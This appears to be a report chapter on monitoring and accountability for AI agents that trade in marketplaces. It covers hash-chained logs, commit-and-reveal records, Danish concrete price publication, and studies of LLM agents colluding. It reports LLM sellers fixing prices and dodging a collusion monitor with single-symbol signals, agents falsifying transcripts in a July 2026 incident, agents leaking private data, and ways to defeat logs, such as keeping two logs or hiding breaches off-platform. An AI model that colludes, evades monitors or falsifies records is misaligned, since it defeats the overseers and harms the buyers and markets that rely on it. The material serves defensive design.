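In the camera market, a detection chance of 0.5 and a sanction of $250 gave an expected penalty of $125, enough to deter a breach that gains $100. If 40% of activity is hidden, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 0.6 × $250 = $75, and cheating becomes profitable. The platform would then have to raise the sanction to about $334 to restore deterrence. With the original sanction, deterrence fails if more than a fifth of the activity is hidden.

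The loss is greater if agents move their breaches into the hidden part. If 90% of breaches happen there, the expected penalty is only $12.50, and the sanction would have to be $2,000. If they all happen there, no sanction is large enough. The hidden part can be small, since two sellers' agents can fix a price in one private chat.

A platform can respond by making hidden activity less attractive and checking it occasionally. Suppose a seller that moves a deal off the platform loses payment protection worth $60, which reduces its gain from a hidden breach from $100 to $40. If complaints or audits expose one hidden breach in five and the penalty is $250, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $250 = $50, which is more than the seller gains. Without the $60 loss, the same checks would fail because the $100 gain would exceed the expected penalty.

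### A log that reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log relies on digests, which are short codes that a program calculates from records. The same record always produces the same digest, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same digest.

Each entry in the log includes the digest of the entry before it. The buyer's log might look like this, although real digests are much longer:

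| Entry | Record | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00, limit set to $20,000 | none | a41c |
| 2 | Tuesday 14:00, limit lowered to $10,000 | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Wednesday 11:00, agent accepts $16,000 | 7e09 | d35b |

Every evening, the buyer sends its latest digest to the marketplace, which notes the time. If the buyer later changes entry 2, that entry's digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The buyer could recalculate entry 3 as well, but its new digest would differ from d35b, which the marketplace has had since Wednesday. The chain therefore protects the record only because somebody else holds a copy of its latest digest.

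The marketplace received 7e09 on Tuesday evening, so the entry about the lower limit existed before the deal. This rules out the seller's suspicion that the buyer invented it on Thursday.

But the log can't show that the entry was true. A dishonest buyer could record a low limit before every negotiation and ignore it, just to have an excuse to cancel. The log also can't reveal what the buyer never recorded, such as a message sent through another channel. The buyer could keep two logs and send different digests to the marketplace and the seller, who would find out only by comparing digests. The buyer can also rewrite each day's entries until it sends that evening's digest.

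The agent must also be unable to tamper with the program that writes the log. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts in the July 2026 incident, and a chain of digests would preserve anything an agent falsified before the program recorded it.

### Commit now, open later

A digest lets a company commit to a record without showing it to anyone. When the buyer lowers its limit, it sends only the digest. If a dispute follows, the buyer gives the record to an arbitrator, who recalculates the digest and compares it with the one the buyer sent. If no dispute arises, the seller never learns the limit.

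Outsiders can guess a short record from its digest. If the record contains only a limit, and limits are always round thousands up to $100,000, the seller can calculate all 100 possible digests and see which one matches. The buyer's program should therefore add a long random number to each record before calculating the digest, and reveal that number only when it opens the record.

A company may also want to reveal one log entry while keeping the rest hidden. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines digests in pairs until only one remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the company reveals that entry and about 20 digests.

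The contract has to specify what happens if a firm refuses to open a record or has lost it, since nobody can reconstruct a record from its digest. One option is to rule against that firm on the point the record would have settled. The contract should also require numbered entries. Otherwise the buyer could commit to two records, one with a limit of $10,000 and one with a limit of $20,000, and open whichever favours it.

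Sometimes a seller needs to verify something about a buyer's agent before agreeing to a deal. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that let the agent prove, for example, that it has sufficient funds without disclosing its account balance.

### What visibility costs

The two firms would have had little to argue about if the seller could have seen the buyer's limits, but a sales agent that knows the buyer will pay up to $20,000 has little reason to settle for $16,000. A company also can't take back customer data or trade secrets once another company has them.

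LLM agents do not reliably protect private information. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked it at a rate of roughly 40% when summarising meetings, despite explicit instructions to protect it. One remedy is to give agents only placeholders, such as "customer ID", and have an ordinary program insert the real values for recipients entitled to them.

Records also cost money to store and much more to examine, even when AI does most of the reading, as it did after the July incident. Human reviewers with too many cases start to approve them by reflex. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and planting known errors among the cases to measure how many the reviewers catch.

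### Published prices for Danish concrete

Visibility can also help firms that want to keep prices high. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, describe how this may have happened in Denmark. Concrete producers had public list prices but gave customers large, confidential discounts. In October 1993, the competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around and force prices down.

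The first figures appeared in April 1994. Between January and October of that year, the average price of the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. Prices at four plants around Aarhus, Denmark, initially varied by up to 30% around their average, but this variation later fell to between 2% and 4%. The authority ended publication in December 1996.

The deterrence condition helps explain why publication could have this effect. Firms that tacitly keep prices high must deter one another from secretly offering discounts. Suppose a secret discount earns a firm 100 but, if its rivals notice, starts a price war that costs it 250. If rivals notice 30% of discounts, the expected loss is 75, so discounting is profitable. If published prices raise that share to 90%, the expected loss rises to 225 and discounting is no longer profitable. The authority would then be doing the monitoring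 that the firms needed to keep prices high.

The firms could have told one another their prices, but a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them, as Albaek and colleagues note. The authority's figures came from invoices, so rivals could trust them. A shared log that no competitor can falsify could likewise give pricing agents reliable information about rivals' prices.

Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before publication or from regions without it, and construction was recovering from a recession, which could also have raised prices. However, concrete output was still below its 1991 level, the industry probably had ample spare capacity, and cement had become cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants had few close competitors. Publication is therefore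 the most convincing explanation for the price rise, but it has not been proven.

A marketplace could reduce this danger by keeping each firm's prices private and publishing only averages. Delaying publication may not be enough, since the Danish figures were typically three months old. The public log in the two-firm market would pose a similar risk if it let competitors read each other's output.

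### Agents that know someone is watching

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) varied whether sellers could message each other and whether anyone monitored them. Five sellers and five buyers, all LLM agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers, so the competitive price was $90. The table shows results for sellers running on GPT-4.1.

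| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers cannot exchange messages | $87.71 |
| Messages without oversight | $90.52 |
| Messages with oversight | $86.24 |
| Messages without oversight, pressure for profit | $96.26 |
| Messages with oversight, pressure for profit | $96.16 |

When there was oversight, the sellers were told that they would lose their licences if they colluded. Another model read all their messages and scored them for collusion. If this model gave the top score, the program limited every seller's messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow to suggest a lower price.

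Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the warning or the shorter messages caused the drop. The price with oversight was close to the price without any messages, which suggests that losing the message channel may have mattered most. In the coding teams that Ozer and colleagues studied, telling agents that a human auditor read their chat barely changed how often they reported cheating.

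When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, prices rose to about $96 with or without oversight. An agent's owner can therefore undo the effect of a platform's warning with a few lines of instructions.

Other researchers have given agents secret channels. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) had agents play a bluffing game, in which 79.6% of 1,869 secret messages revealed the sender's cards to a partner. *Colosseum* uses secret channels to test whether agents collude without being prompted. To isolate the effect of being watched, an experiment would have to change only what agents are told about who can read the channel.

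### Monitoring without a central observer

On the open internet, no marketplace observes most of the activity. Any monitor is therefore imperfect and can't distinguish some violations from permitted behaviour. For example, a platform that monitors payments but not chats can't detect whether a seller has promised the same camera to two buyers. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) proposes replacing a norm that the monitor can't fully check with one that it can, chosen to catch as many of the original violations as possible. The platform might forbid sellers to accept a second payment before they cancel the first sale, though this rule would miss a double promise if only one buyer paid.

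Another approach is to combine many partial views. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a system in which software attached to each agent converts what the agent observed and did into digests. The software sends these in small records through neighbouring agents to several servers, which organise them in a version of a Merkle tree. The raw data stay with the agent.

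The servers check for lasting changes in a measure such as how unequally rewards are distributed. If the measure's normal value is 0.30 and the allowed excess is 0.05, a reading of 0.45 adds 0.10 to a running total. With an alarm threshold of 0.50, five such readings in a row trigger the alarm, but a single one does not. The system then traces which agents' actions seem to have led to the problem. Each further link in the causal chain multiplies an action's weight by 0.8, so more distant causes count for less.

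Besides digests, the shared records contain each agent's reward in readable form, because the servers can't measure inequality from digests. For a company's agent, this might expose private information such as the profit on each deal. Digests can confirm a record in a dispute, but nobody can search them for price-fixing.

Alqithami also advises deleting the raw data in agents' temporary storage once the digests are safely stored. This protects privacy, but unless someone has kept another copy, there will be no raw data to examine in a later dispute.

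Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulation runs with programs that learn by trial and error, not LLM agents. In a typical setting with 50 agents sharing a resource, the share of interactions that broke the rule fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. Detection alone did not reduce it. Nearly all the improvement came from a software patch that overrode the choices of agents the system held responsible. A fixed limit on every agent's requests eliminated violations, which suggests that blocking works better when the rule is this simple.

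The system was better at finding culprits. With 10% of agents malicious, its top suspect was correct 97% of the time on average when it could assign responsibility. But the simulations used an ordinary event log without cryptography, so they did not test whether the system withstands tampering. Storage could also be a bigger problem than Alqithami suggests. He puts the log of 100 agents over a million steps at 492 megabytes, but the paper's formula gives about 6.6 gigabytes.

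### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were originally to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

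The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for some investigations. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident about seven months later, when a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted those from the incident.

The Act would probably not cover the server purchase, because ordinary procurement is not on its list of high-risk uses. Even for high-risk systems, it does not require tamper-evident logs or a way to link one company's records with another's. The buyer and the seller would have to agree on both in their contract or through the marketplace's rules before their agents start to negotiate.
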